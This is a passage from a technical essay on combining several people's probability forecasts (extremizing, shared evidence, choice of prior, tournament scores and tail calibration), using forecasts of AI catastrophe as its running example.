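In the simplest version, N forecasters each see a share of the same size, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their particles in common. The best joint forecast then comes from converting each probability to the normal scale (by inverting Φ, which does much the same job as taking log odds), averaging, and multiplying the average by

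γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

We can read γ as the number of separate forecasters that the group is worth. For five forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence, the formula gives:

| Overlap between any two (λ) | Worth how many separate forecasters (γ) | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

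Most of the value of extra forecasters is lost by the time they share half their evidence. Five forecasters with that much overlap count for less than two who share none. When the overlap is complete, averaging is exactly right. As the overlap shrinks, the best rule becomes more like a vote, in which each forecaster adds private evidence to one side or the other. Satopää and colleagues use this to explain why teams of superforecasters need little extremizing. The members know a lot and tell one another what they know, so each forecast leaves out little evidence.

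These factors all apply to distances from 50%, because a total that is as likely to be positive as negative implies a prior of one half. Satopää and colleagues chose this prior because it seemed the least informative and many practical questions, such as sports bets, start near even odds. They also prove that a small push towards the nearer extreme is more likely to improve the average (taken on the normal scale) than to harm it, but the proof assumes the 50% prior.

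They note that the model can accommodate other priors if we move the threshold away from zero. This can greatly change the pooled estimate for rare events. Suppose two forecasters each see a different tenth of the evidence and both say 0.4%. Their pooled estimate is about one in 100 million if the threshold is zero, but 1.5% if the threshold is set so that the prior is 0.1%.

In principle, analysts can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts, treating answers far from the prior as signs of well-informed forecasters and answers close to one another as signs of a large overlap. The panel's answers differ by a factor of 2,000, so an analyst using this method would infer little overlap and extremize strongly. But random error alone can scatter small probabilities that widely, so the analyst might be extremizing the forecasts of a panel with no private evidence.

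### When shared evidence calls for less confidence

Lichtendahl and colleagues study the case where all the forecasters share some evidence that the person combining their forecasts doesn't have. In one of their models, the forecasters estimate the chance that the next borrower will default on a loan. Before seeing any data, everyone considers every default rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, so the prior probability of default is 50%. After seeing n borrowers, t of whom defaulted, the right forecast is (t + 1)/(n + 2).

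In this example, two experts have each seen two borrowers. The first saw two defaults and says 75%. The second saw one default and says 50%. The average is 62.5%.

If they saw four different borrowers, the group has seen three defaults out of four, and the joint forecast is 4/6, or 66.7%. That is further from 50% than the average of their forecasts, so we should extremize the average.

Now suppose the two experts have one borrower in common. The first expert saw two defaults, so the common borrower must have defaulted. The second expert saw only one default, so their private borrower must have repaid. Together the experts have seen two defaults among three borrowers, and the joint forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The experts' reports haven't changed, but the joint forecast is now closer to 50% than the average is, so we should anti-extremize. The average was too high because the common default raised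 both forecasts, while the repayment lowered only the second expert's.

Their general formula subtracts the shared evidence k − 1 times, just as it does the prior, so in effect shared evidence becomes part of the prior. To combine people's private evidence, we should measure it as the change from what they all believed after taking in the shared evidence.

Counting shared evidence only once can overturn the panel's result. Suppose all five people started at 0.1% and then read the same published arguments, which on their own would take any reader to 1%. Any difference between a forecast and 1% then comes from private evidence, which raised the estimate for the people at 3% and 20% and lowered it for the other three. The log odds of 1% are −4.60, and the five forecasts' log odds sum to −26.50, so the joint log odds are −26.50 − 4 × (−4.60) = −8.1, or about 0.03%. This is below the original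 0.1%, because the panel's combined private evidence weighs against catastrophe, whereas the same forecasts gave 76% when we treated all the evidence as private.

People who forecast AI catastrophe may well share much of their information. There are no past cases to study, so they rely heavily on published arguments, and many have read the same ones. Lichtendahl and colleagues consider shared information common among experts in general, who often use similar models or have had similar training. If five people read the same book and each moves from 0.1% to 0.5%, the group has only the evidence in that book. Treating their answers as separate evidence would again produce an estimate of about 76%.

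There is a case for some extremizing even here, because forecasters who share sources may use different information from them. Satopää and colleagues count as information only what a forecaster uses. Two people who watch the same campaign speech can therefore have different evidence, if one attends to what the candidate says and the other to how the audience reacts. Likewise, one reader of an essay on AI risk may focus mainly on the technical argument and another on how companies behave under competition. Some forecasters also have evidence they can't publish, such as what they have seen inside an AI company.

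The right extremizing factor depends on whether readers of the same arguments disagree because they noticed different things or because they weigh the same things differently. In the second case, there is no further evidence to add up, so a factor above 1 would make the pooled estimate more confident without justification. Forecasts of AI catastrophe probably rest mostly on public arguments, so a factor close to 1 seems easier to defend than one well above it.

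### A factor for unknown overlap

Analysts typically choose the extremizing factor that would have worked best on past forecasts, as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive one from theory instead. They treat the problem as a game in which the analyst picks a rule, and an adversary then picks what each forecaster knows so as to make the rule perform as badly as possible.

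No rule can guarantee anything without some limit on the adversary. If two forecasters each learn one random bit, and the answer is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, then each must report one half, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require that each piece of evidence add less the more one already knows. They call their version of this condition "projective substitutes".

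Their rule applies when the analyst knows the prior. It takes the arithmetic mean of the k forecasts and moves it away from the prior by a factor of

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

The factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows. It is a compromise between the best factor when the forecasters all have the same evidence, which is 1, and the best factor when each contributes a separate part of the answer, which can be as high as the number of forecasters, k. Someone with all the evidence would improve on the prior by some amount, measured by squared error. For five forecasters, the rule guarantees at least 41% of that improvement, and the plain average guarantees at least 34%.

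*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) adapted the result for people who pool probabilities by applying the factor to the average of the log odds. It uses 50% as the default reference point and recommends a historical base rate "more hesitantly", for questions where that rate is known and fairly stable. A commenter on the post objected that 50% is just as arbitrary, and that extremizing away from it shouldn't work well if the forecasters' common prior lies elsewhere. Sevilla agreed, and said the hesitation was mainly due to a lack of academic precedent.

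The commenter is surely right about rare events. Sevilla reports good results on Metaculus questions, but about 36% of those events happened, which is too close to 50% for us to learn much from them about priors of 0.1%.

For the panel of five, the factor of 1.53 can produce three very different results:

| What the analyst extremizes | Reference point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, as in the original proof | 0.1% | 7.1% |
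| Average log odds | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Average log odds, Sevilla's default | 50% | 0.030% |

The highest is more than 200 times the lowest. The proof covers only the kind of calculation in the first row, and it concerns estimates of numerical quantities in general, such as economic growth. Sevilla acknowledges that the step to log odds is a separate argument. According to the post, Neyman thought it unclear what the prior means when people pool forecasts, and he would rather take the factor from data. The guarantee also concerns squared error, which, like the Brier score, hardly penalizes a tiny probability that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

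Diminishing returns may also be the wrong assumption for AI catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when two independent conditions both hold, and their probabilities are 2% and 5%, so the prior is 0.1%. One forecaster learns that the first condition holds and estimates 5%, while another learns that the second holds and estimates 2%. Anyone who knew both facts would be certain of a catastrophe, but every simple pool gives a figure between 2% and 5%, and even multiplying the likelihood ratios gives only 52%. Arguments for AI catastrophe often depend on several steps all being true, and different specialists may each know about one step.

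### An event without an agreed prior

The calculations that extremize from a prior assume that the forecasters share one and that the analyst knows it. For rain in Phoenix, the weather records supply it. AI catastrophe has no such record. One person might start from the many earlier technologies that didn't destroy humanity, another from what happened to animals when a more capable species arrived, and a third from 50% as an expression of ignorance. These starting points could easily be a factor of a hundred apart, and the panel's result depends on which one we use:

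| Prior | Extremized by 1.5 | All five answers as separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.035% | 3 in a trillion |
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 76% |
| 0.01% | 3.4% | 99.997% |

For a fixed set of forecasts, a lower prior leads to a higher joint probability, because people must have had stronger evidence to move from that prior to their forecasts. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely might therefore insist on a prior of 0.01% and get a higher joint probability than a larger prior would give.

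The inference fails if the forecasters didn't all start from that prior, and they may well not have. The forecaster who answered 20% might have started there and learned nothing since. That answer would then contain no evidence, and the likelihood ratio of 250 would drop out of the calculation. If the other four did start at 0.1%, their evidence gives a joint probability of 1.2% instead of 76%. A survey that collects only final probabilities can't distinguish this forecaster from one who started at 0.1% and found strong evidence.

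The commenter on Sevilla's post suggested measuring the prior with a second group of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and would answer without much research. Their pooled forecast would be the reference point for the experts. This might work for an obscure technical question. For AI catastrophe, the second group would have to be people who haven't already absorbed the public arguments, and they are becoming hard to find.

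Theorists have also looked for rules that don't need the prior. For two forecasters with separate evidence, Chen and colleagues recommend multiplying each one's log odds by 0.585 and adding the results, which is the same as extremizing their average log odds away from 50% by a factor of 1.17. In the worst case, the expected squared gap between this forecast and the ideal one is about 0.0255, or a typical miss of 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless when all the candidate answers are below 1%. If the forecasters' evidence can overlap in any way, the best guarantee comes from ignoring the forecasters and always answering 50%. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust forecast aggregation*, found a similar limit for large groups whose members have separate evidence of the same kind. If the analyst doesn't know how that evidence relates to the event, no rule can guarantee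 a better result than a 50% forecast as the group grows.

These are worst cases, and nobody would seriously answer 50% to every question about human extinction. Neyman and Roughgarden assume diminishing returns and get a less pessimistic result. For five forecasters and an unknown prior, the plain average guarantees 34% of the possible improvement, and they prove that no other rule can guarantee more than 36%. By that standard, an analyst who can't defend a prior has almost nothing to gain from extremizing.

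## Forecasting tournaments: pooling rules tested against outcomes

Theory doesn't determine how far to extremize a pooled forecast, or which probability to move it away from, but analysts can test different rules on questions whose answers are now known. In tests with human forecasters, the arithmetic mean has usually scored worst of the three simple pools, and moderate extremizing has usually helped. But most of these questions concerned events far more likely than one in a thousand, and mistakes about tiny probabilities barely change the usual scores.

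### Geopolitical questions

Several of the main tests use forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership within four months. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested pooling rules on the forecasts of more than 1,300 people for 69 such events. Their own rule, which takes the geometric mean of odds and extremizes it (moves it further from 50%), had the best Brier score. The geometric mean of odds without extremizing still beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

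*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that an analyst who picks the extremizing factor after seeing the outcomes may be fitting it to chance. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* addresses this by splitting the events into ten parts, choosing each rule's settings on nine and scoring the rule on the tenth. It covers 462 events from the project, with about 500 forecasters for each. About 20% of the events happened.

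| Rule | Average Brier score | Standard deviation across events |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Mean of the middle 20% of answers | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.063 | 0.117 |
| Extremized arithmetic mean | 0.061 | 0.169 |
| Mean of the five forecasters with the best record | 0.054 | 0.133 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 | 0.159 |

Extremizing helped because the arithmetic mean was on the correct side of 50% for 91% of the events, so pushing it further from 50% usually improved it. Most of these pushes were downwards, since four in five events didn't happen. An extremizing factor of about 3 cut the average score by about 40% (lower scores are better).

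The last column of the table shows that the extremized mean's scores vary much more than the plain mean's, because it does very well on most events and very badly on a few. It is still a good choice for someone who wants the best average score over hundreds of questions, but less clearly so for someone who cares mainly about one disaster.

The skew-adjusted rule is relevant to handling a lone high answer, like the 20% in the panel of five. It checks whether the forecasts extend further to one side than expected from their mean and spread, and treats this as a sign of a dissenting minority. Past questions determine whether the rule then moves the pooled forecast towards such minorities or away from them. In the project's data it moved towards them, and the pooled forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 95% of events.

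So dissenters on these questions tended to have useful information. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* conjectures that such information comes in large pieces, such as conclusive evidence that only a few people have. This seems less likely for AI catastrophe, where someone who estimates 20% and someone who estimates 0.01% have probably read the same arguments. The rule also needs at least 30 forecasters per event and 30 settled events as training data.

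The settings that fitted best raise a problem for the theory, which says to extremize away from the base rate. The suggested defaults multiply the log odds of the mean by 4 and subtract 1, before any adjustment for skew. This formula leaves a mean of 58% unchanged and lowers anything below it, so the reference point is 58%, although only 20% of the project's events happened. One reason may be that the subtracted constant also corrects for people whose answers are consistently too high.

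The same defaults must also work for a second dataset, in which about 100 people judged each of 500 general knowledge statements. Half of the statements were true, but the mean answer was above 50% for about three quarters of all 500. Many of the false statements were true ones with a key word changed that still sounded plausible. A fitted reference point can therefore reflect a shared bias unrelated to the forecasters' prior, and there is no reason to expect the same bias on another subject.

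### Metaculus and the choice of factor

On Metaculus, extremizing had more mixed results. Simon M, a commenter on an online forum, scored several pools on about 850 settled yes-or-no questions, typically with around 80 forecasters each. The geometric mean of odds scored better than the median, which scored better than the arithmetic mean. But extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 raised its logarithmic penalty from 0.371 to 0.387 and left its Brier score almost unchanged. We would expect this if extremizing produced a few confident misses, because the logarithmic score penalizes those much more heavily than the Brier score does.

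Simon M's explanation was that the crowd had changed. By the site's own measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. Extremizing makes forecasts more accurate when the crowd is underconfident and less accurate otherwise, so a factor that suits old questions may be wrong for new ones. Simon M also thought extremizing made less sense where forecasters can see one another's answers, because they then have less private information to combine.

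A smaller factor of 1.5 did improve the scores. But when Simon M chose the factor for each question from the previous 100 questions, as an analyst would have to do in practice, the extremized pools scored almost the same as the unextremized ones over roughly the last 200 questions.

Sevilla adapted Simon M's script and applied it to 899 questions. The scores below come from pools that give more weight to recent forecasts:

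| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

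The best result comes from extremizing away from 36%, the share of these events that happened. This agrees with the theory, but Sevilla concedes that the comparison is slightly misleading because nobody knew that share until the questions had closed. The share stayed fairly stable over time, so a forecaster could have estimated it from earlier questions, but forecasters can't do this for AI catastrophe.

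The table also weakens the case for averaging log odds in itself. Before extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean by 0.022 on the logarithmic score, but the lead shrinks to 0.005 when each uses its best extremizing factor. Most of the geometric mean's advantage therefore came from making an overly cautious crowd's forecasts more extreme, and extremizing the arithmetic mean does this nearly as well.

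Weighting mattered at least as much as the choice between simple pools. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds has a penalty of 0.410, worse than that of the weighted arithmetic mean. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a related result from 2024, in which a pool that used a regression model's output as weights beat one that weighted people by their confidence.

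### Loans and used cars

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested pooling rules on rarer events and far more cases, though their forecasters were three statistical models instead of people. One dataset covers 1,056,724 home loans that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted. The other covers 72,983 used cars that a retailer bought in 2009 and 2010, of which 12.3% were defective. The models estimated each risk from facts such as the borrower's credit score or the car's age. The researchers pooled the three estimates and scored the pools on cases they had held back.

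| Rule | Logarithmic penalty, loans | Logarithmic penalty, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Weighted mean | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Weighted mean, then an S-shaped extremizing curve | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Log odds with a fitted factor | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| The researchers' rule, with a term for the base rate | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

The plain average did worse than the best model alone in both studies. The S-shaped curve, which pushes a forecast towards the nearer of 0% and 100%, made the weighted mean worse. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that in their framework such a curve is appropriate when the forecasters' information is negatively correlated, meaning one tends to have evidence for the event when another has evidence against it. Such correlation is rare, and especially unlikely for three models that all learned from the same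 records.

Their own rule moved the average further from the base rate in about 80% of cases and closer to it (anti-extremizing) in the rest, all in the same data. It won by very little, and they present the results as evidence that the method is plausible, not that it is superior. Allowing for the base rate lowered the penalty on loans by only 0.0002 compared with the log odds rule. But an average score over a million ordinary loans can hide a very large effect on a small forecast. In the panel of five, changing the reference point from 50% to 0.1% multiplied the pooled forecast by about 31.

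### Bias, information and noise

A score shows how well a pooling rule did but not why. To find out why, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the Bias-Information-Noise model to the Good Judgment Project's data in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. The model resembles the partial information model, except that forecasters can also treat irrelevant signals as evidence.

The model compares each forecaster's total with the real one across many events. Bias is the difference between the two averages. Information is the covariance between the two totals, or how closely the forecaster's total rises and falls with the real one. Noise is the rest of the variance in the forecaster's total. In the model, forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, so they state probabilities as if they had neither.

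Researchers can estimate these quantities once they know the outcomes. They can then treat the pooled forecast as if it came from one more forecaster, and calculate how much each of the three changes contributed to its better Brier score. For people without training who worked alone, the results were roughly as follows:

| Method | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Falls | Rises | Falls |
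| Trimmed mean or median | Falls | Rises less | Falls |
| Probit average | Falls | About the same | About the same |
| Regularized Bayesian Aggregator | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Prediction market | Falls | Falls | Rises most |

The probit average works like the geometric mean of odds, but uses the normal curve in place of log odds. The Regularized Bayesian Aggregator uses the spread of the forecasts to estimate how much of the disagreement must be noise, and combines some of the rest as separate information. It needs a prior, which the researchers set at 50%.

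Thirty days before a question closed, taking the arithmetic mean reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. It also added bias and lost information, which cancelled about 0.02 of that improvement. This is the compression towards 50% that the theory of random error predicts, and it remained when the crowd grew from 5 people to 75. The probit average avoided nearly all of it.

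But the individual forecasts were also too close to 50%, and the probit average preserved that bias. Only methods that could move beyond an average reduced it. In this tournament, extremizing away from 50% therefore both combined separate information and corrected the bias. On forecasts 50 or 60 days ahead, the Bayesian rule gained more from correcting the bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect that people are about equally ignorant of distant events, and that private information appears only as the outcome approaches.

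If that is right, forecasts for 2100 should contain little private information for extremizing to recover. The main reason to extremize would then be a shared bias towards 50%, and analysts would have to show that such long-range forecasts have that bias.

Complicated pooling rules also helped less when the forecasters were more skilled. For superforecasters, the differences between the pooling methods were small and not statistically significant, and simple averaging worked about as well as any other method except shortly before a question closed. When most of a crowd had worked in the same team, the Bayesian rule did worse than the probit average because it treated some of the noise as information. A rule that learned its corrections from past questions sometimes also treated noise as information in longer-range forecasts.

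### What the scores show below 1%

Suppose the right probability is 0.1% and a pooling rule says 1%. The error increases the expected Brier score by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

In Sevilla's table, the Brier scores of the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ by 0.006. That is about 75 times the expected penalty for a tenfold error on a rare event, so a rule could make that error on every rare event and its score would barely change. The logarithmic score is more sensitive. Its expected penalty for the same error is 0.0067, nearly a third of the gap between the two pools on that score.

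Luck also strongly affects any such comparison. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% beats one who said 1% by 0.000099 in Brier score. If it happens once, the forecaster who said 0.1% does worse by 0.0179, which offsets the advantage from about 180 questions where it didn't happen.

Counting events directly doesn't avoid the problem. If each of n independent questions carries a 1% risk, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99ⁿ, which is just below 5% at n = 300. It therefore takes about 300 questions without a single event to cast doubt on a 1% forecast by the usual 5% standard. Even if the true risk is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 events will happen and leave the matter unsettled. Casting the same doubt on a 0.1% forecast takes about 3,000 questions. Questions about the same war or company are not independent, so the number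 needed in practice is higher.

A coarser test is feasible. A forecast of 4.7%, the panel's arithmetic mean, begins to look doubtful after 63 independent questions with that forecast have passed without an event. Researchers could collect a few hundred questions on which the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ as much as they do for the panel, and see which is closer to the truth, at least for questions of that kind.

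The existing data contain few usable cases, and the Metaculus data contain none. The script used for both analyses reads each question's forecasts from a grid that runs from 1% to 99%, so no individual forecast or simple pool of forecasts can be below 1%.

The Good Judgment Project let people answer 0%, but analysts had to alter those answers before converting them to an unbounded scale. Satopää and colleagues changed every 0% to 1%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* moved all forecasts slightly towards 50% before averaging their log odds, which turned 0% into 0.05%. The first value is 20 times the second, a large difference in the range that matters for extinction forecasts. The published scores are averages over all the questions, so they don't show how any rule did on questions about the rarest events.

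The loan records are more promising because, among more than a million loans, there are probably many with a default risk below 1%, and an analyst could score the pooling rules on those alone. This would test how the rules handle rare events, but only when they pool forecasts from algorithms using the same data, and the results might not carry over to people.

Applying a tournament's factor to smaller probabilities is therefore a guess. Extremizing the panel's arithmetic mean of 4.7% away from 50% by a factor of 3, which worked well for the Good Judgment Project, gives 0.012%, or about one in 8,300. If the mean had been 1%, the same factor would give one in a million. We can't tell from the tournament results whether events with such forecasts happen that rarely.

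### Grading the tail

Grading forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards exaggeration, even though those are the cases we care about. Imagine 1,000 possible disasters, each with a 1% chance, of which ten occur. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 50%. On the ten disasters alone, the average logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for the first forecaster and 0.69 for the second, so the second seems far better. Over all 1,000 cases the penalties are 0.056 and 0.69, so the first is better. People make this mistake when they praise whoever predicted the last financial crisis without asking how many other crises that person predicted.

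Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, offer a better method for quantities such as rainfall, where a forecast gives a probability for every possible amount. They start from an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and show that using several scoring rules together doesn't help. The 0.000081 above gives a sense of why, since a forecast can be badly wrong about an extreme outcome with almost no effect on its average score.

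They instead choose a high threshold and make two checks. In the first, which tests occurrence, they divide the share of cases in which the outcome passed the threshold by the average probability the forecasts gave of that happening. The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. If heavy rain fell on 0.4% of days and the forecasts gave it an average probability of 0.2%, the ratio is 2, and the forecasts were too low.

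The second check concerns severity, and uses only the cases that passed the threshold. For a threshold t, the forecast implies a distribution for the excess x, the amount by which the outcome goes beyond t:

Fₜ(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

where F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than y. If the forecasts are right, the observed excesses should fall evenly across this distribution, with a tenth of them in its top tenth, for instance. If half of them fall there, the forecasts make extreme events look too mild.

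Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who overstates the probability of every extreme outcome tenfold can still pass the severity check, because the exaggeration cancels out of the formula. Only the occurrence check detects this error, because its average includes the cases in which nothing happened. The severity check can detect a forecaster who is right about how often extremes occur overall but has no idea when they are coming.

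Analysts can run only the first check on a yes-or-no question about extinction, and no outcome has yet passed that threshold. Forecasters could instead give a distribution for the damage that AI incidents will cause each year. Analysts could then compute the occurrence ratio at thresholds that some incidents pass, and see whether it drifts as the threshold rises. Using that trend to judge forecasts of extinction would still require assuming that small incidents and extinction follow the same pattern.

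### Forecasts over 25 years

Most tournament questions close within months. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers forecasts that look up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, plus 40 questions about secession and border changes. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. Within 25 years, 12% of the nuclear events and 23% of the border changes had happened.

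These rates are low for such a long period, but still far above 1%. The researchers avoided variables with less than a 5% chance of change over 25 years. Their scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and they told people to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. An answer of zero could mean 4% or one in a million, and no pooling rule can recover the difference.

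Tetlock and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator. With enough forecasters, the Bayesian rule did better over 5 and 10 years, and the arithmetic mean did slightly better over 25. This fits the suggestion that disagreement about the distant future is mostly noise. The evidence is modest because the groups were small and many of the questions concerned the same few regions. The Bayesian rule also had an unfair advantage, since its prior was the actual base rate for each period, but it still did slightly worse over 25 years.

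On average, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders, although the underestimate was statistically significant only over five years. Adjusting all the forecasts on the assumption that people exaggerate unlikely events would therefore have improved the nuclear forecasts and made the border forecasts worse.

People also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave less for the longer periods than this formula implies. They may have thought that the risk would fall over time. But if they failed to adjust their first answer enough, the error is a shared bias that pooling preserves. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 cover an even longer period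 and could have the same bias.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on nuclear proliferation put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No attack occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred in the first 10 years, their scores would have been worse, with a logarithmic penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others.

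Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for forecasts of cataclysms because it gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss such events. But logarithmic scoring can't make up for having only one outcome to score. The group's longer forecasts won't help much either. For the 100 years to 2097, the experts said 40% and the others 42%, so the outcome will hardly distinguish between them.

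## Experiments: how people and language models state rare probabilities

Tournament scores reveal very little about forecasts below 1%. Researchers can learn more from experiments, either by asking the same people a question in two forms and measuring how far their answers move, or by asking about events whose true probabilities are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has used the first method with members of the public and the second with language models.

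### The same people, two forms of question

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks, recruiting them through Prolific, an online survey platform. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

In the first round, respondents answered in percentages. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 2% figure falls between those of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%), and Karger first wondered whether anyone had learned anything by consulting the specialists.

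The institute then went back to the same people. This time it showed them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Percentages, no examples | Odds, with examples | Fall in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

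The respondents came from one sample, so differences between samples can't explain the fall. They also probably didn't learn much about AI between the rounds. But the questionnaire changed in two ways at once.

Karger suspects that people who write down a small number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. If so, an answer of 2% means little more than "unlikely". Karger also recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and put the probability at about 15%.

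The second set of answers may be no better than the first. People who get the same question again, this time with a list of tiny probabilities, may take the list as a hint that their first answer was too high. The institute tested this by removing the lowest examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or were only trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, a person who picks the lowest number on whatever list appears has given a rank rather than a probability, much like the Metaculus users who chose the lowest answer the site allowed.

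The median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes: it was 40% as large in the first round and 50% in the second. Medians of separate questions don't have to behave like shares of a whole, but the participants may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea how large any of these dangers is.

The form of the question biases everyone's answer in the same direction, and no pooling rule can remove that bias. The form also affects how much the choice of rule matters. If only 1% of respondents had stuck to 2% for AI in the second round, the arithmetic mean would have been at least 0.02% (one in 5,000), which is 6,000 times the median.

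### Examples or odds?

Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One blamed the odds format, arguing that we associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a one in a thousand chance feels high, although they are equal. Another thought the very low examples had a stronger effect than the format, and proposed a test. One group would see percentages with rare examples, such as 0.0003% for dying from lightning over a lifetime. The other would see odds with common examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident.

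The two new groups, together with the two versions the institute has already used, would cover all four combinations of format and example. If the first new group gave the tiny answers, the examples would be responsible, and if the second did, the odds format would be. Asking for "1 in N" is an easy way to avoid rounding near zero, but it isn't neutral if the format alone lowers answers by a factor of a thousand.

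Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then moved to one in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000. The right answer is around one in 50,000, so the guess went from at least 20 times too low to about 30% too low. This is a single anecdote, and lightning was a well-chosen comparison, but it is some evidence that reference probabilities can make answers more accurate rather than just anchor them.

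### Would experts move too?

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the same discussion that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed views on the risks, so the wording was less likely to sway them, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

The person who had raised the problem agreed with the direction but objected that nobody knew the size. A fall could be smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. If the change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the reply would be correct and the published numbers would still be useless. Applied to the tournament's medians for AI extinction, those reductions give about one in 260,000 for superforecasters and one in 330,000 for experts. These figures are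 nearly equal, whereas the published medians differ by a factor of eight.

The evidence so far supports the objection, and the point about existing views is weaker than it seems, because experts who settled on a figure by reading other people's percentages were influenced by the format as well as the arguments.

In September 2024 Karger told Rodriguez that the institute had not yet tried the reference probabilities on superforecasters or experts, and no such replication seems to have appeared since. Pavel Atanasov was then leading a larger experiment to compare ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. In forecasts collected from a few hundred people so far, some ways were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether that would remain true. Such experiments need questions with known answers, such as deaths from lightning, but extinction has no base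 rate. Karger hopes to work toward questions about extinction in steps, for instance by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person 50 years from now.

### A thousand replays

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) write questions whose true probabilities they can measure. They run a simulated world up to a certain moment, save it, and write a text report on its state and history. A language model reads the report and gives probabilities for later events. The researchers then restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers and count how often each event happens. If a flood occurs in 15 of 1,000 replays, its true probability is about 1.5%. They can then compare the forecast with that number instead of with a single outcome, which is mostly luck.

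The method can test forecasts of one in a hundred but not of one in a million. An event that never occurs in 1,000 replays could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, and the logarithmic scoring treats any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%.

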